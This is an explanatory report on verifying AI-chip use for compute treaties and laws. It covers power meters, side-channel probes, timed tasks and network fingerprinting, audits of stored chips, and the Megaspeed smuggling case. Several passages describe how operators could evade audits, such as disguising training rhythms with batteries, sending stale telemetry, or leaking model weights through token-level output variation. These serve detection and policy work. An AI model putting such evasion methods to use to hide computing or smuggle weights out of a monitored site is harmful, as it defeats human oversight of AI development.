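An auditor can check an operator's reports much more precisely by metering the cooling separately. The electricity entering the building has to equal the electricity going to the servers, the cooling and everything else, apart from small losses. If the meters on the known equipment add up to 18 megawatts and the main meter shows 22, something is using the other 4. Electricity companies use the same method to find stolen power. The method can be very precise. Parshall found that two billing-grade meters on either side of a transformer at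 the Caltech campus agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, 25 times better than their rated accuracy.

Even then, the auditor has to use the chips' reports to predict how much power the servers should draw. If that prediction is off by 5% for servers drawing 12 megawatts, about 600 unreported chips could go undetected. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would take about 482 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

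The operator can also hide unreported chips by over-reporting the power that declared chips use. If half of the declared chips were idle but sent old readings from a busy day, thousands of unreported chips could draw the difference in power and the site's total would still look right. Meters on individual racks would expose this, because the supposedly busy racks would draw less power than reported and the others would draw more.

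*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates the maximum amount of hidden computing consistent with a given power record. Kimpson and colleagues call this limit weak against an operator that is trying to cheat, but Kimpson notes that it tightens sharply if the auditor can re-run the declared work. That makes sense, since re-running a job shows how much electricity it needs.

*How to Catch a GPU* points out that a utility's meter also misses power that the operator generates itself. At a site with its own gas turbines, the auditor needs meters on those too. Meters at the declared site wouldn't help if the 8,000 chips were running somewhere else. The chips would draw about 12.8 megawatts at the other site, and Parshall says satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts. But finding a building in a satellite image doesn't show what is inside it, and many factories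 use that much electricity.

### A training rhythm in the site's power

Total power draw can't distinguish 3,000 chips that are training from 3,000 that are processing prompts at full speed. Kimpson and colleagues therefore look for the one-second training cycle in the power draw of the whole site, where it should be much clearer than on a single chip because all the chips' power dips at the same time.

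The cycle varies in length because chips warm up, network links get congested, and one slow chip holds up the rest. A test for a single fixed frequency therefore soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a faint signal as its frequency drifts.

They had no power measurements from a large training site, so they tested the method on simulated ones. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. It still worked when the run accounted for only a fifth of the simulated AI power, which suggests that a run on 3,000 of the operator's 12,000 chips might be detectable.

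A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Most smart meters at American businesses record power only every 15 minutes or every hour, so they can measure a site's total consumption but not the rhythm of its power draw.

There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a false alarm rate of 1% per period would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from all the periods, which reduced false alarms to roughly one per thousand innocent sites per day.

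They also simulated eight ways to disguise the rhythm. Only one, which made the training steps very irregular, hid much from the method. Its strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed 87% of the runs. The irregular steps also made training less efficient. In tests with a very small model, training needed 93% more computing to get an equally good result. If the same penalty applied to the 3,000-chip run, 96 days of training would become about 186, but nobody has measured the penalty at that scale.

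A battery between the meter and the chips could hide the rhythm without slowing the training. It would charge while the chips exchanged results and discharge while they computed, so the meter would record a flat load. Operators may also install such batteries for a legitimate reason, since large swings in demand cause problems for the grid. The auditor can put a second meter between the battery and the chips, or meter the battery itself, since its charging would follow the same rhythm. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meters have to go there too.

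The method can detect only training in which all the chips work in step. It can also raise false alarms when inference has a similar cycle or when a chip's own power management produces one.

### A probe on the power cable

A side channel is a physical trace of computing that someone can measure from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp measured one by clamping a coil around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. The coil detects the magnetic field of the changing current. They took 10 million readings a second, compared with one a second in Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry.

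The study used 930 five-second traces, covering inference and three kinds of training on 17 language models, plus 25 other workloads such as sorting data or leaving the chip idle. The classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have scored 55%.

All the inference traces came from processing input text rather than generating output, so the experiment tested the kind of inference most like training. The weight update stands out because the chip spends most of that step moving data through memory, which briefly lowers the current and changes its fluctuations.

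Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces of training with four different disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three:

| Disguises | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Three of the four | 99–100% |
| The fourth | 48–88% |
| The fourth, with an added rule that looks for the weight update | 98–100% |

The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp reported the slowdown. At those speeds, the operator's 3,000-chip run would take 134 to 314 days instead of 96 to process the same training data, which would give the auditor more time to detect it.

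The probe responds only to changes in the current and can't measure its steady part, so an auditor can't use it to find a chip's average power, check a reported figure of 300 watts or help calculate FLOP. Those jobs require an ordinary power meter. The probe's fast measurements can also reveal details of the model, which gives operators a reason to object.

Installing the probe requires access to the inside of the server, and someone would probably have to be on site to make sure nobody moves it. The operator can see which chips have probes and could train on the others, so the auditor would need either a probe on every chip or another check on the rest. The volume of data is easier to deal with. Accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. At that rate and two bytes a reading, 12,000 chips would produce about 79 terabytes a day, but the auditor could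 process the readings on site and keep only the results.

The 97% may not carry over to other equipment. Kimpson tried two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings from an H200. The one trained on disguises labelled all of his ordinary prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one kind of hidden training entirely. His equipment recorded the current differently from theirs, so this is a harsh test, but an auditor would face similar differences.

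Kimpson's own method instead compares the current with recordings of the operator's declared work and raises an alarm when they differ. In his experiment, the declared work was a small language model reading prompts, generating text or waiting. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training. It also found all 188 bursts of training hidden between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds.

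The experiment produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 12,000 chips would produce about 1,360 false alarms an hour. The chip was busy for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often a busy chip would raise false alarms. An auditor would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raise them together.

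The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. That failure is obvious, but a worse one occurs if the operator secretly trains while the auditor is recording. The recordings that set the alarm threshold lasted 28 minutes, and adding 90 seconds of training to them completely hid one kind of disguised training. The monitor still raised no alarm during declared work and caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

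Kimpson recommends that the auditor supervise the recordings, spread them over several days and test the monitor with hidden training that closely resembles the declared work. Spreading them out matters because a reference recorded in one session flagged 29% of the same work on other days. It's unclear how well the method would handle an operator that serves dozens of models and updates them every few weeks, since the auditor would have to record each one.

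### Timed tasks

A chip that is already busy takes longer to do extra work. The timed tasks of Monfared and colleagues rely on this: the auditor sends a chip a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took. They tested four kinds of task:

| Task | What it uses | Chip tested | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a number that meets a condition | General arithmetic units and memory | T4 | Times vary widely, so it takes many trials |
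| Long chain of calculations, each needing the result of the last | General arithmetic units | T4 | Keeps the chip working |
| Search using large matrix multiplications | Tensor Cores | H100 | Times vary widely, and it uses a lot of power |
| Answer a question about data stored in memory | Memory | H100 | Fills most of the chip's memory |

In the first two tests, running a language model on the T4 slowed the answers to both kinds of puzzle. With the search puzzle, a model using 9 GB of memory caused a longer delay than one using 2 GB. These tests are weak evidence about modern data centres, because the T4 is a small chip from 2018. Matrix multiplication is more relevant because it competes directly with AI work for the Tensor Cores, and on the H100 larger models again caused longer delays.

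In the memory test, the auditor fills 60 GB of the H100's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. At an unpredictable moment, the auditor sends a new random number, and the chip has to combine it with data from across the 60 GB. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 trials, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to measure even over a network. When Monfared and colleagues loaded a model with 72 billion parameters onto the same chip, some of the random data no longer fitted and the answers slowed down.

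A prompt, correct answer shows that the chip had 60 GB of memory to spare at that moment, but not that it was idle. An 80 GB H100 would still have 20 GB free, and 8,000 of them would have 160 TB free in total. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 GB at two bytes each. Training needs several times that, but an operator could still spread a large run over the free memory, though probably inefficiently.

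Timed tasks suit chips in the "on and idle" state much better than a busy fleet. The auditor can take up nearly all the memory of an unused chip, or have it solve matrix puzzles for an hour, and an honest operator loses nothing. On chips that serve customers, Monfared and colleagues found that the continuous puzzles noticeably slowed the service. The memory test barely affected speed or power, but it took up space the operator would normally need.

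The auditor should also test all the chips at once. Otherwise, an operator with 4,000 idle chips could use them to answer for another 4,000 that were training. If every chip holds different random data and all are questioned together, one chip can't easily answer for another.

None of these tests work on a chip without power, so they can't confirm that 8,000 chips are in boxes. Monfared and colleagues also did not measure how often their tests would wrongly report a chip as busy or idle, and they present the results as indicators, not proof. A slow answer could come from a network delay or an overheated chip, and even a correct "busy" result doesn't show whether the chip is training.

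### Recording the network traffic

Data passing between chips or servers could show much more directly what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a connection. Taps could be placed on each chip's links, or between servers or racks, where there is less data but also less to learn from it. One tap could fill a 1 TB drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to save random samples or analyse the data as it passed.

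Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose watching only the traffic that enters and leaves the data centre. Their device would work roughly like this:

1. All the site's outside connections pass through the device.
2. The device calculates a hash of each batch of data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
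3. The auditor receives only the hashes, and the operator has to keep the data itself.
4. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
5. The facility re-runs the declared work and checks that it gives the recorded output, without showing the data to the auditor.

The operator can't change the data afterwards, because it would no longer match the hash. The auditor needs to check only a small part of it. If the operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks give the auditor a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

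Passive splitters divide the light in the optical cables to give each side its own copy of the traffic, so neither has to trust a processor that the other built. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the auditor. The device also delays data slightly and overwrites unused parts of messages so that nobody can hide information in the messages' timing or format.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, and the parts to cost much less. They think the design could scale to sites with more than 100,000 chips.

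The records would be useful for checking the operator's claim that its 12,000 running chips only serve customers. Reading or generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, a third of the 6 needed to train on it. If the chips serve a 70-billion-parameter model at 20% of peak speed, they should handle:

12,000 × 10^15 × 0.20 ÷ (2 × 70 billion) ≈ 17 million tokens per second

If the recorded traffic contains only 13 million tokens, customer use does not account for about a quarter of the computing, equal to the work of 3,000 chips. This check is rough because models often reason at length before they answer, and those reasoning tokens may never leave the building.

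The device's biggest limitation is that it can't detect work that stays inside the data centre. It doesn't prevent hidden training and only makes it harder to get the finished model out. An operator that wanted to use the model in the same data centre might not need to send it anywhere.

The operator could also still smuggle a model out, but more slowly. A model's answers vary slightly between runs for harmless technical reasons, and an operator could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token without a re-run exposing it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to get a 1 TB model out in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the operator's 12,000 chips would need about 39 days. Software that gives exactly the same answer every time would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers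 already use it. The auditor would still have to watch the building for hidden radio links and for people carrying drives out.

### When two measurements disagree

Kimpson compares an alarm from his monitor to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. The same approach suits the other checks, because nearly every disagreement between a report and a measurement has an innocent explanation. The size of the disagreement often helps to identify the right explanation.

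Suppose the readings from the 12,000 chips imply 12 megawatts of server power, and the site's meter shows 22. Cooling and other equipment would have to draw the other 10 megawatts, which is 83% of the server power. That is high but within Parshall's range, so the auditor should check the cooling meters before accusing anyone. If the site's meter shows 30 megawatts, cooling and other equipment would have to draw 150% of the server power. Hot weather is a poor explanation for that much, and the auditor should visit the site.

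| Disagreement | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reported use, high site power | Inefficient cooling, other equipment or crashed monitoring agents | Chips are working without reporting | Meter the cooling and the racks separately, then inspect any rack that draws unexplained power |
| High reported use, low rack power | A faulty sensor, or an outdated list of which chips are in which rack | The operator is sending old or invented readings, perhaps for chips that are elsewhere | Read the serial numbers and test a few chips against a trusted meter |
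| Normal chip power, high server power | The main processors are preparing data | The operator is disguising training | Ask what the main processors are running and re-run a sample |
| Reported inference, but a one-second rhythm in site power | Servers that only read prompts, or a large batch of model tests | Training | Compare the times with job records and put probes on the chips involved |
| Current probes raise alarms during declared work | A new model, or too few reference recordings | Undeclared work, which may be training | Record the new work under supervision and see whether the alarms stop |
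| A chip reported as idle is slow to answer timed tasks | Network delay, overheating or maintenance | Another job is using the chip | Repeat the test at random times and check the rack's power |
| Heavy reported serving, little customer traffic | Long reasoning, or use by the operator's own staff | Training labelled as serving | Match the declared jobs to the recorded data and re-run a sample |
| Very steady site power although the chips report large swings | Batteries that protect the grid | Batteries that hide the training rhythm | Meter the power between the batteries and the chips |

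## Accounting for chips that send no telemetry

The operator's 8,000 stored chips have no power, so they can't sign a reading, complete a timed task, or use any electricity for a meter to record. A chip that sends no telemetry may well be in storage, but it may also be broken, resold, being shipped abroad, or training a model in a building the auditor doesn't know about.

The rule for short gaps in the readings, which counts every missing hour as training, doesn't work for chips that send no telemetry. Under that rule, 8,000 stored chips would pass the EU's threshold within weeks, and a company whose building wasn't ready would soon have to report a nonexistent model to the European Commission. Assuming the chips are in storage is no better, because all 8,000 could then train a model without anybody counting the work. The auditor needs positive evidence that the chips are in their boxes,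 and for now that mostly means sending people to inspect them.

### Listing the stock

The operator first gives the auditor a list of every stored chip's serial number, server and warehouse. The operator can leave chips off this list, so the auditor has to compare it with records that other people keep.

Nvidia's records alone aren't enough to trace a chip to its user. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is an opportunity for smugglers, but it should also leave a record. Nvidia knows which chips it sold to the server maker, the server maker knows which server each one went into, and customs officers record what crosses the border. To cover later sales,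 the think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that the US government require companies to report to it each time they export a controlled chip or transfer ownership of one.

If the sellers' records show that the hypothetical operator bought 20,000 chips, and 12,000 are sending readings, the other 8,000 should be in the warehouse. If the records show 21,000, the operator has another 1,000 chips to explain, even before anyone inspects the warehouse.

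### How many servers to check

With eight chips to a server, the 8,000 chips fill 1,000 servers. An inspector could check every server, but that would be slow. Employees used to track chips by following a shipment and accounting for every sealed crate, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes as expensive and prone to abuse. Checking a random sample of servers is much cheaper than checking them all.

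The inspector should pick serial numbers at random from the list and ask the operator to produce those servers. Picking crates from the warehouse floor would be a mistake, because it would leave out any servers missing from the warehouse.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 servers are missing and the inspector asks to see 58. The chance that all 58 are present is:

950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 893/943 ≈ 0.047

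The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 10 servers are missing, the inspector needs about 259 checks for the same chance. The table also shows how long the missing chips would need to reach the EU's threshold at 40% of peak speed.

| Servers missing | Chips missing | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Servers to check for about a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
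| 375 | 3,000 | 96 days | 7 |
| 125 | 1,000 | 289 days | 23 |
| 50 | 400 | 2 years | 58 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 years | 259 |
| 1 | 8 | 99 years | 950 |

For a law with a compute threshold, 58 checks are probably enough, since any gap they are likely to miss is too small to matter for years. Export controls are harder to enforce this way because each smuggled chip is a violation, even if there are only 80.

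Detecting a given number of missing chips takes a bigger sample when the stockpile is larger. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. That would fill 75,000 eight-chip servers. About 58 checks would again reveal a loss of 5%, but 5% of this stockpile is 30,000 chips, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about ten days. An inspector would need to check around 4,360 servers to have the same chance of detecting 50 missing ones.

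The inspector also has to open the crates, because a server can be in the right place without its AI chips. Tom's Hardware mentions smuggling schemes in which companies removed the chips from their servers after an inspection. Reading the numbers printed on the chips is better than reading the label on the crate. The inspector could also switch on a few servers so that their chips can sign an attestation report, since a printed number is much easier to fake than a key inside the silicon.

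### Seals, return visits and the first switch-on

Chips can be moved after they pass an inspection. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that chips were installed in data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. According to the report, server companies inspected the installations, which were then dismantled, and the chips were shipped to China, where DeepSeek used them.

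Numbered seals that break visibly when someone opens a crate can make return visits quicker. After checking the first sample, the inspector seals all the crates, and on later visits checks the seals' numbers and looks for damage instead of unpacking servers. But a seal is no evidence of what was in the crate before it was sealed, and a determined operator might forge a seal or cut through the back of the crate, so the inspector should still open a few crates each time.

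Small samples also add up over several visits. If the same 50 servers are missing all year, inspectors who check a fresh random sample of 20 on each of four visits have about a 98% chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

How often an inspector should visit depends on how soon the operator could start using the chips. If a hall with power is next door, the operator could install the 8,000 chips and pass the EU's threshold within a few months, so the inspector should come often and with little warning. If the operator's only new hall is a year from completion, a visit every six months may be enough, although the chips could still go to somebody else's data centre.

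When the operator installs a server, each chip should go through attestation as soon as it has power and a network connection. The auditor matches the chip's identity to the list, reclassifies it from stored to running, and expects readings from then on. Any chip that is neither in the warehouse nor sending readings needs an explanation.

This first check can't show that a chip has never run. An operator could train on it offline for six months and then put it back in its box. Detecting that would take a tamper-proof meter inside the chip, and the operator's chips don't have one.

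### Locating chips from a distance

In October 2026 CSET published a study of whether regulators could use location checks to catch smugglers. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

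In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a congested network can delay a reply from the building next door.

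CSET puts the accuracy of chip location at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in a warehouse or the data centre across the road. A chip's location also doesn't show what it is computing.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and ping-based checks. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result.

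The servers for a ping-based system would be cheap by industry standards. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate by the think tank IAPS that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The cost might be lower, since a demonstration on H100s used servers that Google already runs. The chips would also need a firmware update.

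The cheaper method doesn't work on a chip in a box because the chip can't reply. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Reuters that location checks would separate the chips that very likely haven't been smuggled from the rest. The operator's 12,000 running chips could be in the first group. All 8,000 stored chips would be in the second, along with any that had actually gone to China. An inspector could use the checks to work out which chips to look for, but somebody would still have to visit the warehouse.

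An owner might also cheat by extracting a chip's secret key, which would let another machine answer in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip could potentially do this. They propose recognising the chip by its hardware characteristics instead of by its key. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

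An auditor can't assume that a missing chip is sitting in storage, because it may have been smuggled. Tavenner's introduction to the study cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures smuggled computing power in H100-equivalents and estimates a total of between 290,000 and 1.6 million through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Feldgoise says nobody knows whether the undetected share is closer to 50% or 90%.

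### What Nvidia checks after delivery

Nvidia already visits some customers after delivery. Martin quotes the company as saying these visits are meant to ensure that its products "remain where they are permitted to be". The visits check location and possession, but they don't require anyone to find out how many chips are switched on or whether they are training a model.

Fortune (2025) relays a report that Nvidia also asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. This leaves the checks to companies that want to keep those customers. Some compliance audits may also be fake. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) lists fake audits among the methods smugglers used in two cases that came to light in March 2026.

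### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to reconstruct an inventory afterwards. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today (2026).

The best evidence is about the company's purchases. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records cited by Thairath Online show that by November 2025 the company had imported around 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. More than half were from the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

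Much less is known about where Megaspeed installed them. According to Tom's Hardware, US inspectors visited its Malaysian data centre in late 2024 and reportedly found servers still sealed in their crates. Sealed crates alone are weak evidence of smuggling, since Amazon and Microsoft have also had chips they couldn't plug in. But US officials also noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres had room for. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip including cooling, the figure assumed for the invented operator, 136,000 chips would need about 218 megawatts. An auditor can compare a company's chip imports with its data centre capacity without any telemetry.

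When Nvidia's teams visited Megaspeed's data centres, they saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, although customs records imply at least 68,000. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but wouldn't say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number unaccounted for (Crypto News Navigator). Without a count of the stored chips, the visits can't show that the missing chips were in storage.

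Nvidia's account has other problems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia also gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, which Bloomberg found was 50,000 too low. An inspector who randomly sampled the counted chips could have found every chip in the sample and learned nothing about the other 50,000.

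Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that some of Megaspeed's equipment was still in boxes and that Nvidia had met resistance when it tried to inspect some units (The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026)). Yet Malaysian import data, which Stanciuc also cites, indicate that Megaspeed received at least 17,544 new GB300 chips in November 2025.

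An indictment that US prosecutors unsealed on 8 December 2026 suggests that a buyer could use a front company to keep purchases out of a search of sales records. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Super Micro told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). The co-founder pleaded not guilty to earlier charges in the case. If the allegation is true, the seller's records would list a Japanese customer, and a search for Megaspeed's name would miss as many servers as the invented operator has in storage.

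Prosecutors also allege that a Chinese executive working on Megaspeed's behalf helped coordinate shipments to China. Free Malaysia Today carries a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)).

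The public figures cover chips that Megaspeed imported and chips that visitors saw. They don't show how many were running or whether any were training a model, although Megaspeed did rent chips to customers such as Alibaba. A few random checks against a complete list would probably have revealed whether a large share of the chips was missing. If a tenth of the 68,000 Blackwell chips were missing, a request to see 29 chosen at random would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

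### Stored chips in proposed agreements

A treaty that limits training would have to cover storage, because a government could otherwise declare its best chips idle and train on them in secret. Scher and Thiergart's proposals deal with this mainly through their first goal, locating AI chips wherever they are. In their chip-hour accounts, each stored chip also adds 8,760 hours a year that a government has to explain. The other side could reasonably accept intact seals and successful random checks as the explanation.

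Even if an agreement covered sites with as few as 5,000 chips, which they suggest may be necessary, a government could split 8,000 stored chips between two warehouses and stay below the limit at both. Requiring each side to declare its total stock across all sites would close that gap.

The weight snapshots in Shavit's scheme could provide stronger evidence about past use if the chips can save them. A chip that had never left its box should have no snapshots, so an inspector could switch on a random sample of chips and check for them. That would help detect chips that somebody had used offline and repacked. Shavit's comparison with nuclear inspections is less helpful here because it concerns how people configure and run centrifuges.

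Rival governments might accept inspections of a warehouse more readily than inspections of a data centre, because an unused chip contains no model or data to steal. But even if a government's storage claim is true, it could later withdraw from the agreement, install the stored chips and start training. An agreement could give the other side months to respond instead of days by requiring governments to store chips away from any data centre that could run them.

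## What telemetry gives away, and who objects

A boxed chip is doing no work, but the operator's other 12,000 chips are running somebody's model, and their readings contain information about that work. While the auditor worries that the readings are false, the operator worries that somebody will use accurate readings against it.

### What an outsider could learn

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the Fleet Intelligence agent collects, in more detail than the company's general description of the service. The list contains no code, weights, prompts or answers. It does include Tensor Core activity and the number of bytes each chip sends and receives over its direct links to other chips, both of which help identify training. The agent also records each server's name, internet address, last start-up time, software versions and used disk space.

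Suppose a rival company got the readings from the month when 3,000 of the operator's chips trained a model. It could repeat the auditor's calculation and get about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that by 6 gives the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, about 5.2 × 10^23. The model could have 70 billion parameters and have been trained on 7.4 trillion tokens, or it could have twice as many parameters and have been trained on half as many tokens.

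Network traffic could show which it was. When groups of chips exchange uncompressed gradients at two bytes per parameter, a group that sends 140 GB after each step is training a model with about 70 billion parameters. So the traffic that helps an auditor recognise a large run can also reveal the model's size. When the 3,000 chips stop for good, the rival can guess that a new model is on its way.

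Activity on the serving chips rises and falls with customer demand, so a lasting drop after a competitor's launch would suggest that the operator had lost business. Telemetry also reveals spare capacity from idle chips, which could help a customer negotiate a lower rental price. Nvidia could use the same information to judge how badly the operator needs its next delivery. Nvidia notes that energy totals help show which "workloads or tenants consume the most power over time", so a cloud provider's telemetry includes information about its customers.

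The agent also collects each chip's lifetime count of memory errors. Nvidia suggests using this count to decide which chips to retire first, and a buyer of second-hand chips could use it to bargain.

The software versions may be the biggest security risk, because an attacker could use them to find servers with a known flaw. An auditor needs some of these details for attestation, but server names and disk space are almost no help in telling whether a chip is training.

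Faster measurements reveal more about the model. One reading a second shows roughly how hard a chip is working, while Gargiulo and Kulp's faster probe could pick out the weight update. Other researchers have reconstructed model designs from the electromagnetic signals that GPUs give off. So operators have most reason to refuse the very probes that would free an auditor from relying on their software. Discarding most of the readings would help, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well without them, but the operator would have to trust whoever discarded them.

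### Cloud providers and their customers

Cloud providers rent chips to competing companies, which expect confidentiality. Heim and colleagues want providers to help regulators check on large AI customers, but they call balancing privacy against risk a critical challenge. They would limit the records to high-level information, such as how much computing a customer used. Checking details such as the type of training data would currently require access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest of their code and data.

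Private companies in other industries already check their customers and keep records on behalf of governments. Airlines verify passengers' identities, and banks verify their customers' to prevent money laundering. These precedents are a good answer to the objection that a provider should never look into its customers' business. They are less reassuring to a customer who fears that a competitor will see the results.

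Providers also worry about losing business. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign public bodies, and could drive AI work to countries with weaker rules. The industry has already objected to requirements to track where chips are, a much narrower demand than reporting what they are doing. Transformer reports that two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the Chip Security Act's "burdensome" tracking requirements.

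Cloud companies don't necessarily object to the measuring itself. In NVIDIA's launch announcement, Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, praised Fleet Intelligence for catching faults early. NVIDIA's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* explains that a customer can invite its cloud provider to view its data, and that the provider then sees slightly more hardware detail than other invited viewers. But the access covers the customer's whole organisation, which may be more than it wants to share.

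### China's suspicions

China's government has objected much more forcefully. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and statements by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It told Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors (hidden ways to get around a chip's security) and to hand over supporting documents. The aim was to protect Chinese users' data and network security, according to a report from the state news agency Xinhua carried in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons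 Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

The statement did not identify an actual back door. Even if the technology was mature, that wouldn't show that Nvidia had put it in the H20. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that the tracking bill hadn't moved through Congress.

But China had some grounds for suspicion. About a week earlier, the White House had recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips "to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern". China's Ministry of State Security had also just warned that foreign manufacturers might build back doors into chips and use them to collect data. It suggested domestic chips for the most sensitive posts. To Beijing, a chip that sends its location to an American company looks much the same whether the purpose is to catch smugglers or to spy.

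A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for the company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023, the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one less than two months after it began, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products.

The pressure on Nvidia grew over the following weeks. A Chinese state media article called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe" (quoted in The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*). In August, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, most strongly for government and national security work (Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025)). In September, the internet regulator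 told companies to cancel their orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D (Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025)).

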